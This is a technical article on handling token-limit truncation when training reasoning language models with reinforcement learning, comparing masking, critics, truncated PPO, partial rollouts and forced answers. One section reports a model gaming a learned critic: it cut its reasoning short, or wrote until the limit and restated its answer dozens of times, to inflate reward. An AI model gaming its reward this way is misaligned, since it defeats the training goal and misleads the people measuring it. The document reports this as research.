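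kalomaze cites Open-R1, Hugging Face's public attempt to reproduce DeepSeek-R1, as a warning. lewtun (2025), in *[Experiment] Training R1-Zero-like models with Open R1*, published the team's log as the work went on. Early runs trained Qwen2.5-7B on Big-Math, a large collection of maths problems. With plain GRPO, response lengths rose sharply partway through training, and the team suspected that cut-off responses caused this.

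Runs that made four updates from each batch had been unstable, but masking made them mostly stable, and lewtun concluded that overlong filtering was essential to stability. Even so, the truncation rate in such runs grew to about 10%, and on some prompts the model still wrote endless gibberish. In one response, to a puzzle about dwarves and teacups, it reasoned normally for four steps and then produced a string of hyphenated words that never stopped. A mask does not penalise this behaviour, which may also come from making too many updates on the same data, as the team suspected.

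In a new run with the mask, training rewards kept rising, but scores on AIME 2024 and MATH-500, another maths benchmark, rose for a while and then fell. kalomaze suspects the mask caused the drop but admits there are too many other variables to prove it.

The team first looked at the problems in the training set. Removing the easier ones reduced the drop, and when they switched to DAPO's problem set, rewards and test scores rose together. They were probably still masking cut-off responses in these runs, since they had just made masking part of their standard advice. If so, masking alone wasn't enough to cause the collapse.

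Later, in a comment that kalomaze quotes, the team said it had explained the collapse, which went away when it raised the batch from 32 prompts to 128. This is believable, and Wolfe, in *GRPO++*, an overview of improvements to GRPO, calls too small a batch one of the most common mistakes in this kind of training. But kalomaze reads the team's graphs differently. On the Big-Math curves, the run with 64 prompts got worse and the one with 128 hadn't yet. On the AIME 2024 curves, the run with 32 prompts got worse, the one with 64 held up, and the one with 128 seemed to be starting to decline. If batch size were the only cause, the run with 128 prompts should have held up best.

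Masking makes the effective batch smaller, so the two explanations could in principle be the same, but this is unlikely. Even at a truncation rate of 10%, masking would cut a batch of 32 prompts to the equivalent of about 29, a trivial change compared with the difference between 32 and 128. Showing that masking caused the collapse would require repeating a collapsing run with cut-off responses scored as failures and everything else the same, and kalomaze has no such run.

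## Estimating what an unfinished response is worth

Failure scoring and masking both treat a response that was one addition step away from the answer the same as one that was repeating itself. Value bootstrapping can distinguish them, but any error in the value estimate becomes an error in the reward, and critics are often inaccurate on long reasoning.

### The arithmetic at the limit

Suppose a response reaches the limit with no answer, and the critic gave it a 0.6 chance of success just before the last token. With $\gamma = 1$ and no reward, the last error term in GAE is

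$$\delta_T = 0 + V(s_{T+1}) - 0.6$$

If the trainer treats the cutoff as termination, $V(s_{T+1})$ is 0 and the error term is −0.6, even though nothing in the text caused this drop. GAE passes the drop back to earlier tokens, multiplying it by $\lambda$ at each step. At $\lambda = 0.95$, about −0.22 reaches the token 20 places earlier, and almost nothing reaches the token 100 places earlier. At $\lambda = 1$, the full −0.6 reaches every token in the response.

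If the trainer bootstraps instead, the critic reads the whole prefix, including the last token, and will usually return something close to 0.6 again. The error term is then about 0 and the drop disappears. What remains is the change in the critic's estimate over the course of the response. At $\lambda = 1$, the advantage of token $t$ is

$$\hat{A}_t = V(s_{T+1}) - V(s_t)$$

so the update favours a token if the response looked more promising at the cutoff than it did before that token.

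In software, this relies on the separate signals for termination and truncation. Zehnder (2026), in *rl-triton*, a library of fast routines for computing advantages, writes GAE as

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda(1-d_t)\hat{A}_{t+1}$$

where $d_t$ is 1 at any ending, which stops advantages from leaking between neighbouring episodes. The next value inside $\delta_t$ has its own flag, and only a termination sets that value to 0. If a program stores episodes end to end, the next stored value after a cutoff belongs to a different episode, so the trainer has to supply the right one separately.

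It is also easy to count the bootstrap value twice. If a batch ends mid-episode, a program might include the value in $\delta_T$ and also use it as the starting value for $\hat{A}_{T+1}$. The last token in the example would then get an advantage of 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 instead of 0. Zehnder warns that such errors give "finite and plausible-looking" numbers, so a test that only checks for crashes or infinite values will miss them.

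### Success within which limit?

If cut-off responses score 0, a critic learns the chance of a right answer within the training limit. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) defines value this way, as the expected reward when an episode ends, either at the end-of-sequence token or at a maximum length. This is the right quantity when users have the same limit, and in that case there is no value past the limit to bootstrap from.

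Such a critic helps little when users have a higher limit. A response with no answer a few tokens before the limit has almost no chance of finishing, so an accurate critic gives it a value near 0. Bootstrapping then replaces a reward of 0 with an estimate of nearly 0. The critic that Li and colleagues trained, first under a limit of 8,192 tokens and then under 5,120, behaves this way. It gave responses that reached the 5,120-token limit an average score of 0.13, and 14% of those responses were correct.

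Leaving cut-off responses out of the critic's training overcorrects. Suppose 100 responses are at a similar point after 4,000 tokens, with a limit of 8,192. Forty finish in time, and 28 of those are right. The other 60 hit the limit, but 30 of them would have been right with more room. The chance of success with more room is therefore 58%. A critic trained with cut-off responses scored as 0 would estimate 28%, and one trained only on finished responses would estimate 70%.

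The trainer could also bootstrap the critic's own target, as partial-episode bootstrapping does for robots, but this works less well for text. A robot's posture at the limit can also occur early in another episode, which gives the critic data on what follows it, but a prefix of 8,192 tokens occurs only at the limit. No reward ever follows that prefix, so the critic's estimate there depends on what it has learned from shorter prefixes, and nothing in the data will correct a mistake. To learn the value of continuing past the limit, the critic must be trained on at least some responses that did continue.

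### Why critics fail on long reasoning

Many trainers dropped the critic because PPO failed on long reasoning. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with ordinary PPO and an 8K-token limit. The model's responses became much shorter, and it scored 5.6% on AIME, compared with 35.8% for GRPO.

They trace the collapse to two standard settings. The first is starting the critic from a reward model. A reward model learns to score finished responses and tends to give shorter prefixes lower scores. As a critic, it therefore assigns values that rise along a response even when the reasoning isn't improving. Each rise is treated as a gain, so the early tokens get advantages that are too high, and the model drifts towards short responses. The second setting is $\lambda = 0.95$ in the critic's own training targets. The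 weight on the final reward fades within about a hundred tokens of the end, so for most of the response the critic learns from its own predictions.

Their method, VC-PPO, fixes each setting separately:

- Value pretraining freezes the model and trains only the critic, on the actual final rewards, before reinforcement learning begins.
- Decoupled GAE uses $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's targets and keeps a lower $\lambda$, such as 0.95, for the model's advantages.

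With both changes, PPO scored 41.9% at the 8K limit and 48.8% at 16K, where GRPO scored 38.9%. Pretraining the critic for longer didn't always help. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the score was 30.1% with a critic pretrained for 100 steps and 25.1% with one pretrained for 150. Yuan and colleagues suggest that overfitting may explain the drop.

Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, added five more changes and reached 60% on AIME 2024 with the same size of model. Without value pretraining the score was 11%, and without decoupled GAE 33%. One of the new changes sets $\lambda$ according to the length $l$ of the response:

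$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{0.05\,l}$$

For an 8,192-token response this gives about 0.998, so the final error term still has a noticeable effect several hundred tokens back. Removing this rule lowered the score by 15 points. However, the rule also carries a mistaken 0 at the token limit further back. The false drop of −0.6 would still contribute −0.47 a hundred tokens from the end, whereas at $\lambda = 0.95$ it contributed almost nothing there.

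Li and colleagues attribute most of the instability to the size of the updates. Of their runs, 23 of the 29 that made several updates per batch failed, compared with 8 of the 45 that made only one. The runs also differed in their rewards, limits and starting models, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Still, a collapsed PPO run isn't proof of a bad critic.

A stable training run can still have an inaccurate critic. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) tested a critic that looked healthy by the usual measure. Its explained variance, the share of the variation in final rewards that its predictions account for, was between 0.7 and 0.9. The paper then estimated the true values by sampling 256 continuations from each of many partial solutions. Given five possible next steps, the critic picked the best one only slightly more often than chance for most of training. Its errors also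 grew towards the end of a response, which is where a cutoff happens.

*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness over longer stretches of text. The critic's estimate moved in the same direction as the true chance of success 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end. In one solution, a false claim cut the chance of success by 99 percentage points while the critic's estimate rose by 4. Many steps barely change the chance of success, so some of these errors involve differences too small to matter. But in a separate test with a fixed model, accuracy was still only about 51% counting only changes that stood out from the sampling noise.

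Their repair starts from Bayes' rule. If $R$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the log-odds of success change with each token by

$$\log\frac{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R=1)}{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R=0)}$$

which compares how likely the token is in responses that will succeed and in those that will fail. Their critic outputs a number for each token and adds these numbers up to get the log-odds of success. It got the direction right 52.7% of the time, up from 50.7%, and the resulting models scored 7.0 and 8.4 points higher on average than with ordinary PPO. Such a small gain in accuracy seems unlikely to explain so large a gain in score, so the new critic may help in some other way.

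These faults matter more for cut-off responses than for finished ones. When a response finishes and $\lambda = 1$, the critic is only a baseline, so its errors add noise without biasing the update. If the trainer instead bootstraps from the critic's estimate at the cutoff, no real reward enters the calculation, and any error in that estimate affects the advantage of every token. A critic can therefore be accurate enough for ordinary PPO but not for bootstrapping.

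Predicting success from a partial response is hard partly because the critic lacks information. It has to work out both the right answer and how this particular model is likely to continue. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, a 2026 paper on critics that reason in words before giving a score from 0 to 10, even GPT-5 predicted poorly without enough information about the model it was judging. Manvi and colleagues supply both kinds of information by showing the critic other responses to the same prompt along with their rewards, and the critic's accuracy rises with the number of responses it sees. Under a short token limit, this method would need to mark cut-off examples as unfinished, because a reward of 0 would otherwise indicate that their reasoning was wrong.

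### Updating before a response is finished

Truncated PPO uses the critic's estimate only until the real reward is available. In *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization*, Fan, Yue and colleagues (2025) allow responses of up to 24K tokens but generate at most 8K tokens of each response per training step, a limit they call the window. When a response finishes, a new prompt takes its place in the batch. An unfinished response continues in the next step, so a response of 20,000 tokens takes three steps.

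The model trains on the new tokens immediately, even if the response is unfinished. To calculate advantages at the edge of the window, the method assumes that one more token would leave the value unchanged, or $V(s_{T+1}) = V(s_T)$. In the earlier example, both values are 0.6, so the last error term is 0. This assumption is usually a fair approximation, but not when the last token is the first digit of a wrong answer. It affects the advantages of the newest tokens most, so the trainer can leave those tokens out of the update.

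The critic trains only on finished responses, using their actual rewards, so it learns to predict the chance of success within 24K tokens instead of 8K. This keeps it from predicting failure at every cutoff. Long responses, which would be lost under a fixed limit, still train the critic, but a step or two later than short ones.

Truncated PPO also trains the model on the tokens after the cutoff, which ordinary bootstrapping never does. The model writes those tokens in a later step. In the example that stopped at 180 + 24, the model would get credit for reaching that expression in one step and for adding the numbers in the next.

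The method scored 62% on AIME 2024, compared with 60% for *VAPO* and 50% for *DAPO*, all starting from Qwen2.5-32B. It reached similar accuracy to PPO with responses of up to 20K tokens in about 60% less time. This speed-up of about 2.5 times is close to the theoretical value of three, which is the maximum length divided by the window.

The two-point lead over VAPO is small, and Fan and colleagues didn't test the window-edge assumption separately. The assumption probably matters little here because, with $\lambda = 0.95$, it hardly affects tokens more than about a hundred places from the edge. When a response finishes, the real reward likewise has little effect on tokens that far from the end, so nearly all the credit comes from the critic's predictions, at the window's edge and everywhere else. The good score is therefore evidence that training can rely this heavily on a carefully trained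 critic, at least on maths.

### How early a critic can judge a response

In Reward-Free Policy Optimization, the critic's estimate replaces the reward for every response, finished or not. Li and colleagues first trained a 4-billion-parameter model and its critic with ordinary PPO, using about 563,000 responses that a checking program had scored. They then froze the critic and continued training the model with the critic's estimates as the only reward.

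Before doing so, they measured how well the critic could judge a response from its first part alone. They used 1,024 responses, eight for each of 128 problems, with a limit of 5,120 tokens. The table gives the probability that the critic gave a higher score to a response that turned out correct than to one that turned out wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Tokens visible | Responses to any problem | Responses to the same problem | Already finished |
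|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0% |
| 1,024 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0% |
| 2,048 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 14% |
| 3,072 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 40% |
| 4,096 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 62% |
| 5,120 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 76% |

After 256 tokens, the critic is excellent at telling hard problems from easy ones (first column of results), but it can't yet tell good attempts at a problem from bad ones (second column). Only the ability to compare attempts helps here, because subtracting a baseline removes the differences between problems. Even at 1,024 tokens, 98% of the variation in the critic's scores was between problems.

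By 4,096 tokens, many of the responses were complete, which makes them easier to judge. The critic did equally well on the unfinished ones, at 0.84, although only 30 problems had both right and wrong attempts among these. A response counted as right only if it gave the answer within 5,120 tokens, so the critic was predicting whether it would succeed in about the next thousand tokens, not whether it would succeed without a token limit.

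Li and colleagues also report that the critic ranked responses that had hit the limit about as accurately as it ranked the rest. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a cut-off response is marked correct only if it has already stated the answer. The test therefore mostly shows that the critic can spot a correct answer in the text.

### Exploiting the critic's length bias

A critic can rank responses well even if its scores make a bad reward. Among responses to the same problem with the same outcome, this critic tended to give longer ones lower scores (correlation −0.43). When the model was trained on the raw score, it learned to stop reasoning. Within 100 steps, its responses were 73% shorter and its validation accuracy had fallen by 17 points, while the average reward had risen far above the true success rate.

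The obvious fix is to subtract the average effect of length from the score. Li and colleagues tried four strengths of correction, measured relative to the gap in score between right and wrong responses. The model scored 21.2% on AIME 2026 before this training.

| Strength of correction | Change in length | Responses hitting the limit at the end | Best AIME score | Final AIME score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
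| 0% | −35% | 5% | 23.8 | 17.1 |
| 16% | −4% | 23% | 24.2 | 22.1 |
| 34% | +13% | 26% | 25.4 | 19.6 |
| 56% | +34% | 97% | 29.2 | 16.2 |

With the strongest correction, the model reached the highest AIME score in the paper, above the 25.0% peak of PPO with real rewards, and then lost it all. By the end, almost every response reached the token limit. The average response stated its answer 68 times, up from about twice, and 91% of responses never closed their reasoning. A critic that scores unfinished text gives a model no particular incentive to finish, and this model learned to keep earning reward by continuing to write.

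What worked was to correct for length and then turn the score into a yes-or-no reward:

$$\hat r = 1 \text{ if } v - b(\ell) > \tau, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Here $v$ is the critic's score for the last token, $b(\ell)$ is the correction for a response of length $\ell$, and $\tau$ is a threshold. Once a response is above the threshold, the model gains no further reward by raising the score. Response length stayed within 13% of its starting value for more than 300 steps. The threshold came from 512 responses with known outcomes, and the rule agreed with the checking program on 93.4% of them.

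With this reward, the model averaged 41.1% on four benchmarks, compared with 41.8% for PPO with real rewards. Both started at 40.0%, so even real rewards added only 1.8 percentage points. The threshold also became less accurate as the model changed. At first, the share of responses the critic rewarded was at most 1 percentage point higher than the share that were correct, but by step 300 the gap was about 5 points.

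### Training on half-finished batches

The test most relevant to token limits capped responses at 4,096 tokens, which cut off about half of every batch. Li and colleagues refitted the correction and the threshold for this limit. They compared the result with PPO using real rewards, which scored a cut-off response with no answer as a failure. Validation at 12,288 tokens, averaged over 300 steps, gave 47.6% with the critic's reward and 46.6% with PPO using real rewards.

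The starting model scored 47.4% on the same validation problems. Neither run clearly improved on it, so the one-point gap is better evidence that the higher-scoring run avoided harm than that it learned from unfinished responses. Each setting also had only one run. PPO with a slightly higher limit of 5,120 tokens scored 48.3%, higher than both.

The critic's reward in this test was also fairly close to failure scoring. The trainer set the threshold so that the share of rewarded responses matched the share that the checking program marked right under the 4,096-token limit, and the critic's reward agreed with the program on 90.6% of that sample. Most of the cut-off responses would therefore have scored 0 either way. The critic mainly changed the scores of borderline responses, but that was enough to keep responses longer than under PPO.

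The run took 264 GPU-hours, compared with 327 for PPO, because the frozen critic needed no training. Generation was slower because the responses were longer. Preparing the critic had taken about 940 GPU-hours, although that work also produced the model from which both runs started.

A limit of 1,024 tokens failed badly. Only 0.7% of responses finished within it. As the model learned to give quick answers instead of careful ones, the share of training problems solved within the limit rose from 5.5% to 19.3% over the run, while validation accuracy at 12,288 tokens fell from 49.1% to 39.1%.

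Li and colleagues think the critic stops being usable at this point. The ranking accuracy of 0.60 at 1,024 tokens supports this view, but the training run is inconclusive because it used the critic's raw score with no length correction or threshold. The raw score had also made responses shorter and less accurate under an 8,192-token limit, so the short limit may not be the only cause of the run's result.

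They also show why a shortcut for testing the critic can mislead. When they cut long responses down to 1,024 tokens, 88% of those above the threshold came from full responses that were right. When they generated responses under a real 1,024-token limit, only 21% of those above the threshold were right. The two tests measure different things, since a response can be on course to succeed but have no chance of finishing in 1,024 tokens. The first figure is relevant if users will have more tokens, and the second if they won't.

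### Sampling continuations instead

A trainer can avoid the critic by having the model continue from the cutoff several times and counting how often it succeeds. VinePPO, a method from Kazemnejad and colleagues, does this at the start of every reasoning step, sampling nine continuations and using their average reward as the value of that point. The estimate is unbiased for any number of samples because the continuations come from the same model whose success it predicts.

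VinePPO made each training step up to twice as slow for a 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as slow for one with 1.1 billion, since small models otherwise spend less time on each step. But its updates were better, so it still matched PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time PPO took with the larger model and one third with the smaller. It also saved the memory a critic would have used, about 112 GB for the larger model. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, a 2026 paper, also samples from intermediate points, but it has the model mark the boundaries of its own steps as it writes so that the trainer doesn't have to guess where to branch.

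These savings may not carry over to cut-off responses, which are by definition long. If a response stops at 8K tokens and users will allow 32K, nine continuations could take up to 216,000 tokens to value that one response. The estimate would still be rough, since the average of nine attempts has a standard error of 0.17 when the true chance of success is 0.5. The first continuation also finishes the response and earns a real reward, which the trainer could use instead of an estimate.

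Sampling is more practical as a way to test a critic than as a replacement for one.

### When an estimate is good enough

A critic has to do better than the simple alternatives, and a few hundred continuations are enough to find out whether it does. Take a sample of cut-off responses from the current model, continue each one once up to the deployment limit, and record $y = 1$ if it ends with a right answer and $y = 0$ if it doesn't. Then compare the average of $(v - y)^2$ for different choices of the value $v$. If $q$ is the true chance of success, the expected error is

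$$\mathbb{E}\left[(v-y)^2\right] = (v-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The second term is the same for every choice of $v$, so one continuation per response is enough for a fair comparison. Two hundred continuations of up to 24K tokens total at most 4.8 million tokens, not much more than one training step in Li and colleagues' runs.

If a share $m$ of the continuations succeed, failure scoring has an error of $m$, and giving every cut-off response the constant value $m$ has an error of $m(1-m)$. When only 5% succeed, these errors are 0.05 and 0.0475, so scoring every cut-off response as 0 is close to the truth, and even a good critic can improve on it only slightly. Such a low success rate is likely under a generous limit, where most cut-off responses are loops. When half succeed, the errors are 0.5 and 0.25, so there is much more to gain from replacing failure scoring.

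The critic should have a lower error than the constant, even when each problem gets its own constant. Otherwise, it may only be distinguishing hard problems from easy ones, as Li and colleagues' critic did at 256 tokens. Testing this requires a sample with several cut-off responses per problem.

The average level of a critic's scores matters as well as their ranking. In the earlier formula, $c = 1 - v/\bar r$, a value above the accuracy of finished responses makes training favour running into the limit. A critic that ranks responses perfectly can still overvalue them in this way. As Li and colleagues trained their critic from step 200 to step 300, its ranking improved, but more than half of its scores moved outside the range from 0 to 1, so they can't be probabilities. Such scores need recalibrating before use as values, and the test needs repeating during training because the model the critic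 evaluates keeps changing.

On current evidence, bootstrapping is easiest to justify in a run like Truncated PPO, where most cut-off responses will continue and the critic eventually learns how they ended. The case is much weaker when the limit is fixed and no response runs past it, because the critic then has no data on the outcomes it is supposed to predict. Someone using GRPO would also have to train a critic from scratch, which is hard to justify if only a few per cent of responses reach the limit.

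## Continuing the response or forcing an answer

A trainer without a reliable value estimate can get a real outcome instead. It can let the response finish in a later training step, or stop the reasoning at the limit and make the model answer immediately. For the response that stopped at 180 + 24, either method would probably produce 204 and a reward of 1. If a response still needs 10,000 tokens of work, continuing it shows whether the approach succeeds, but forcing an answer produces only a guess.

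### Which parts of a resumed response to train

Moonshot AI trained Kimi k1.5, a 2025 reasoning model, using a method it calls partial rollouts. Each response gets a fixed number of tokens per training step and continues in a later step if it hasn't finished. Gholipour and colleagues say this made training with a 128K-token context practical. The system also looks for repeated text and ends such responses early, since a response stuck in a loop would otherwise keep continuing in later steps.

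If the model is limited to 8,000 tokens per step, it writes the first 8,000 tokens of a 20,000-token response with its original weights, the next 8,000 after one update and the last 4,000 after two. The checker can't score the response until it is finished in the third step, so GRPO can't learn from the first two parts before then. Truncated PPO's critic provides a signal for each part straight away.

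Once the response has a score, the trainer could update on the last part only, and Kimi k1.5's design allows the trainer to leave older segments out of the loss. Every token in the update then comes from the current weights, but the early tokens get no credit for the outcome. This trains the model to finish the sum 180 + 24 but not to reach it, the reverse of what bootstrapping did.

The alternative is to train on all three parts and correct for the age of the older ones. The ratio in the PPO objective becomes

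$$\rho_t = \frac{p_t(\theta)}{p_t(\theta_{v(t)})}$$

where $v(t)$ is the version of the weights that generated token $t$. The program has to save each token's probability when the model writes it. If it recomputes all the old probabilities at the start of the third step, every ratio starts at 1 and the update treats the oldest tokens as new.

Even with the right probabilities, this correction is incomplete because it ignores that the current model may be more or less likely to write the text before token $t$. An exact correction would also multiply by the ratios of all those earlier tokens. If each of 8,000 tokens had become 0.1% more likely, the product would be about 3,000, and one response could dominate the batch. Using only the token's own ratio avoids this but introduces some bias.

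PPO's clipping then drops some old tokens altogether. With an upper bound of 1.2, a token in a correct response gets no gradient once it has become more than 20% likelier than when the model wrote it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, use a loss called CISPO that keeps such tokens and caps their weight instead:

$$\min(\rho_t, \epsilon_{\max})\, \hat{A}_t \log p_t(\theta)$$

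The trainer treats the capped ratio as a constant, so the gradient flows only through the logarithm. Caps of 4, 5 and 8 worked about equally well. CISPO is part of ScaleRL, a training recipe based on more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments. In early comparisons, CISPO reached much higher final accuracy than DAPO's loss. When the researchers put DAPO's loss back into the finished recipe, the model reached about the same accuracy but more slowly, so the choice of loss seems to matter less once the rest of the recipe is sound.

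### How old is too old?

Newer systems interrupt responses more often than Kimi k1.5 does, and so mix more versions of the weights. The survey by Gholipour and colleagues, which covers work up to September 2026, describes several:

- APRIL starts more responses than it needs, stops when enough have finished, and resumes the rest later. It reports 22.5% higher throughput and slightly better accuracy.
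- AReaL interrupts generation whenever the weights change and resumes under the new weights, with a limit on how old the data may be. Throughput was up to 2.77 times as high.
- Laminar sends new weights to each response separately and allows a lag of at most four updates.
- VCPO lowers the learning rate when old data makes the batch less informative, and reports stable training at lags of up to 128 updates.

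ScaleRL uses a similar method, PipelineRL, in which the model continues half-written responses with new weights as soon as they are available. PipelineRL reuses the intermediate results that the old weights computed for the earlier text. The next token's probability therefore depends on both the old and new weights, which is another reason to save that probability when the model generates the token.

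Gholipour and colleagues point out that nobody has measured how accuracy falls as the lag grows, for any type of task. Khatri and colleagues provide some of this data from their maths runs, where maximum lags of four and eight steps performed equally well. A response that resumes once or twice is well within this range.

Resuming responses can also bias the training data toward short responses if the trainer takes whichever ones finish first. If it computed a group's average reward when only five of eight responses had finished, the missing three would be the longest and probably more often wrong, so the baseline would be too high. The trainer should wait for the whole group to finish before computing any advantages.

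*ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a Baidu model, extends APRIL to avoid a bias of this kind across batches. The trainer assigns prompts to training steps in advance, and each step waits for the longest response to its own prompts. Accelerators that would otherwise sit idle start generating responses for later steps, so a long response may be partly written before its step begins. The report calls the method unbiased, but this applies to the order of the data, and a response that started early still contains tokens generated with old weights.

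Some responses aren't worth resuming. ESPO, another method in the survey, computes a score from the model's own token probabilities, stops responses that look hopeless, and treats them as failures. This saved more than 20% of the tokens and reached 46.3% on AIME 2024. Stopping the same share of responses at random reached 42.4%, so the choice of which ones to stop mattered. ESPO estimates a 2.7% risk of stopping a response that would have succeeded.

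### What a forced answer measures

When the reasoning reaches its token limit, the program forces an answer by adding a short instruction to stop thinking, followed by the marker that normally ends the reasoning. The model then writes an answer within a separate, smaller token limit, and the checker grades it like any other.

Forcing an answer gives the cut-off response a real reward and a definite end. But the reward measures how well the model can guess from what it has written so far, not whether it would have succeeded by continuing.

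The earlier algebra shows what this does to training. With $p$ and $\bar r$ as before, and $g$ for the accuracy of forced answers, the average reward and its gradient are

$$J = p\bar r + (1-p)g, \qquad \nabla J = p\nabla\bar r + (1-p)\nabla g + (\bar r - g)\nabla p$$

The middle term, which is new, trains the model to reason so that it has a usable best guess if the limit interrupts it, and to make that guess well. The last term is the push to finish, which is $c = 1 - g/\bar r$ in the earlier notation. If finished responses are right 60% of the time and forced answers 20%, then $c$ is about 0.67, so the push is about two thirds as strong as under failure scoring. Forcing therefore keeps some pressure to finish as long as finished responses are right more often than forced answers.

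That pressure is weaker when the answer is easy to guess. On a yes-or-no question, a response that repeated itself for 5,000 tokens still has about a 50% chance of a reward. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a lucky guess is much less likely.

### Should the inserted phrase carry gradient?

The loss should include both the reasoning and the answer, because the model wrote them. The program wrote the stop-thinking phrase, so it is part of the state, like the prompt. *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) leaves the phrase out of the loss for its method, AnytimeReasoner.

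*Your Models Have Thought Enough* keeps the phrase that forces an answer in the training update, on the grounds that the phrase is short and PPO's clipping prevents extreme updates. But if the program computes the old probabilities with the same weights, every ratio starts at 1, so clipping offers little protection at first. The gradient can also be large for words the model was unlikely to write, and the phrase was inserted because the model was not going to stop. The update teaches the model to imitate the phrase when the forced answer is right and to avoid it when the answer is wrong.

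That may suit the paper's method, JET, which is meant to teach models to stop thinking early. A trainer who only wants to grade cut-off responses should mask the phrase.

### Interrupting responses that would have finished

JET takes a complete response, cuts the reasoning at several points, and forces the model to answer from each one. It does this because reasoning models rarely produce short attempts by themselves. Among 500 responses to one maths problem, almost none had fewer than 1,000 tokens.

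In a preliminary test, *Your Models Have Thought Enough* truncated the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH-500. With three quarters of its reasoning, the model still solved over 90% of the problems it had solved before. With half it solved about three quarters of them, and with one quarter nearly half. Some answers that had been wrong became right. These percentages are probably too optimistic for responses cut off by a limit, because they cover only reasoning that led to a right answer when complete, and a response that hits the limit may still be far from one.

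JET then trains on the full and shortened versions together, with an extra reward for short correct answers. The table compares its results on AIME 2024 with those of ordinary DAPO training.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B before training | 28.7 | 11,046 |
| 1.5B with DAPO | 26.7 | 8,583 |
| 1.5B with JET | 32.0 | 6,641 |
| 7B before training | 51.3 | 9,812 |
| 7B with DAPO | 53.3 | 8,414 |
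| 7B with JET | 54.0 | 7,981 |

The smaller model became more accurate and gave shorter answers. The larger model scored 0.7 points higher with JET than with DAPO, a difference of two attempts in 300, but DAPO was slightly more accurate on average across five maths benchmarks. Forced endings seem to have made the larger model more concise but no better at maths, and some of the shortening comes from the reward for short answers.

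### Training only the decision to stop

Hermes 4 used forced endings in supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates examples and gets no reward. Teknium, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Hermes 4 Technical Report*, had a 14-billion-parameter model that ran out of its 40,960-token context on 60% of LiveCodeBench problems. They collected responses that were still unfinished after 30,000 tokens, inserted the end-of-thinking marker there, and let the model write an answer. They then trained on the marker and the end-of-sequence token alone, and mixed in some of the original training data. (The end-of-sequence token was included only because of a quirk in the training software.)

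| Benchmark | Score before | Score after | Unfinished before | Unfinished after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.0 | 55.4 | 28.2% | 0.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 48.7 | 46.8 | 25.9% | 0.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | 57.4 | 60.2 | 18.2% | 0.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | 28.6 | 42.5 | 60.0% | 0.1% |

Unfinished reasoning almost disappeared, with little loss of accuracy. The large gain on LiveCodeBench is harder to attribute to the forced endings, because in a related experiment a control model that had the same extra training without them scored 46.0. The researchers suspect that the second stage of training happened to correct a bug in the first.

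That experiment used a limit of 20,000 tokens, and its results depended heavily on which tokens the model was trained on. Training on the whole response, including the long reasoning, raised the share of unfinished responses on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 18% to 50%. The researchers think the model learned to imitate habits that prolong reasoning, such as starting paragraph after paragraph with "Alternatively". Training on only the marker and end-of-sequence token reduced the share to 0.4%, but accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 55.0% to 35.4%, presumably because the model now stopped when it still had useful work to do.

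The first problem affects reinforcement learning less, since a wrong forced answer usually counts against the reasoning before it. The second problem remains, because a model that learns to stop at 20,000 tokens will stop there even when a user would allow 30,000.

### Stopping at random points

Qi and colleagues avoid tying the model to a single limit. AnytimeReasoner lets the model think for up to 8,000 tokens, then forces answers from the first 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens of the same reasoning. It samples four answers at each point, each with at most 128 tokens, and averages their scores. If $z_{\le b}$ is the first $b$ tokens of the reasoning, $r$ the average score from there, and $P_j$ the weight of budget $b_j$, the model maximises

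$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_j P_j\, r(z_{\le b_j})\right]$$

A token gets credit only for answers that come after it. Suppose the forced answers are wrong at 2,000 and 4,000 tokens and right at 6,000 and 8,000, and each budget has a weight of 1/4. Every token up to 6,000 then has a return of 0.5, and later tokens have 0.25.

The baseline uses the scores at earlier budgets. For tokens between 4,000 and 6,000, those scores are 0, so subtracting the baseline leaves the full 0.5. By the last 2,000 tokens, the model could already answer correctly, so subtracting the baseline leaves only about 0.11 if each earlier score counts half as much as the one after it. Most of the credit therefore goes to the reasoning that found the answer rather than the checking that followed. The method blends this baseline with the group average, which works better early in a response, when few earlier scores are available.

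The extra answers are short and reuse the stored results for the reasoning before them, so they added less than 10% to training time. The table shows average accuracy on five maths benchmarks for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The last column is the average over 32 stopping points.

| Training | At 8,000 tokens | Over all stopping points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6 | 39.8 |
| GRPO | 50.7 | 43.0 |
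| AnytimeReasoner, reasoning rewarded at 8,000 only | 52.7 | 44.9 |
| AnytimeReasoner, larger budgets weighted more | 52.6 | 45.6 |
| AnytimeReasoner, equal weights | 52.5 | 46.0 |

Training for interruptions barely harmed accuracy at the full budget. A version that rewarded the reasoning only at 8,000 tokens achieved most of the improvement over GRPO. It still trained the model to answer from all four stopping points and used the less noisy baseline. Rewarding the reasoning at random budgets added about one more point of accuracy across all stopping points. Training the model to answer from incomplete reasoning may therefore be useful even in a run with one fixed limit.

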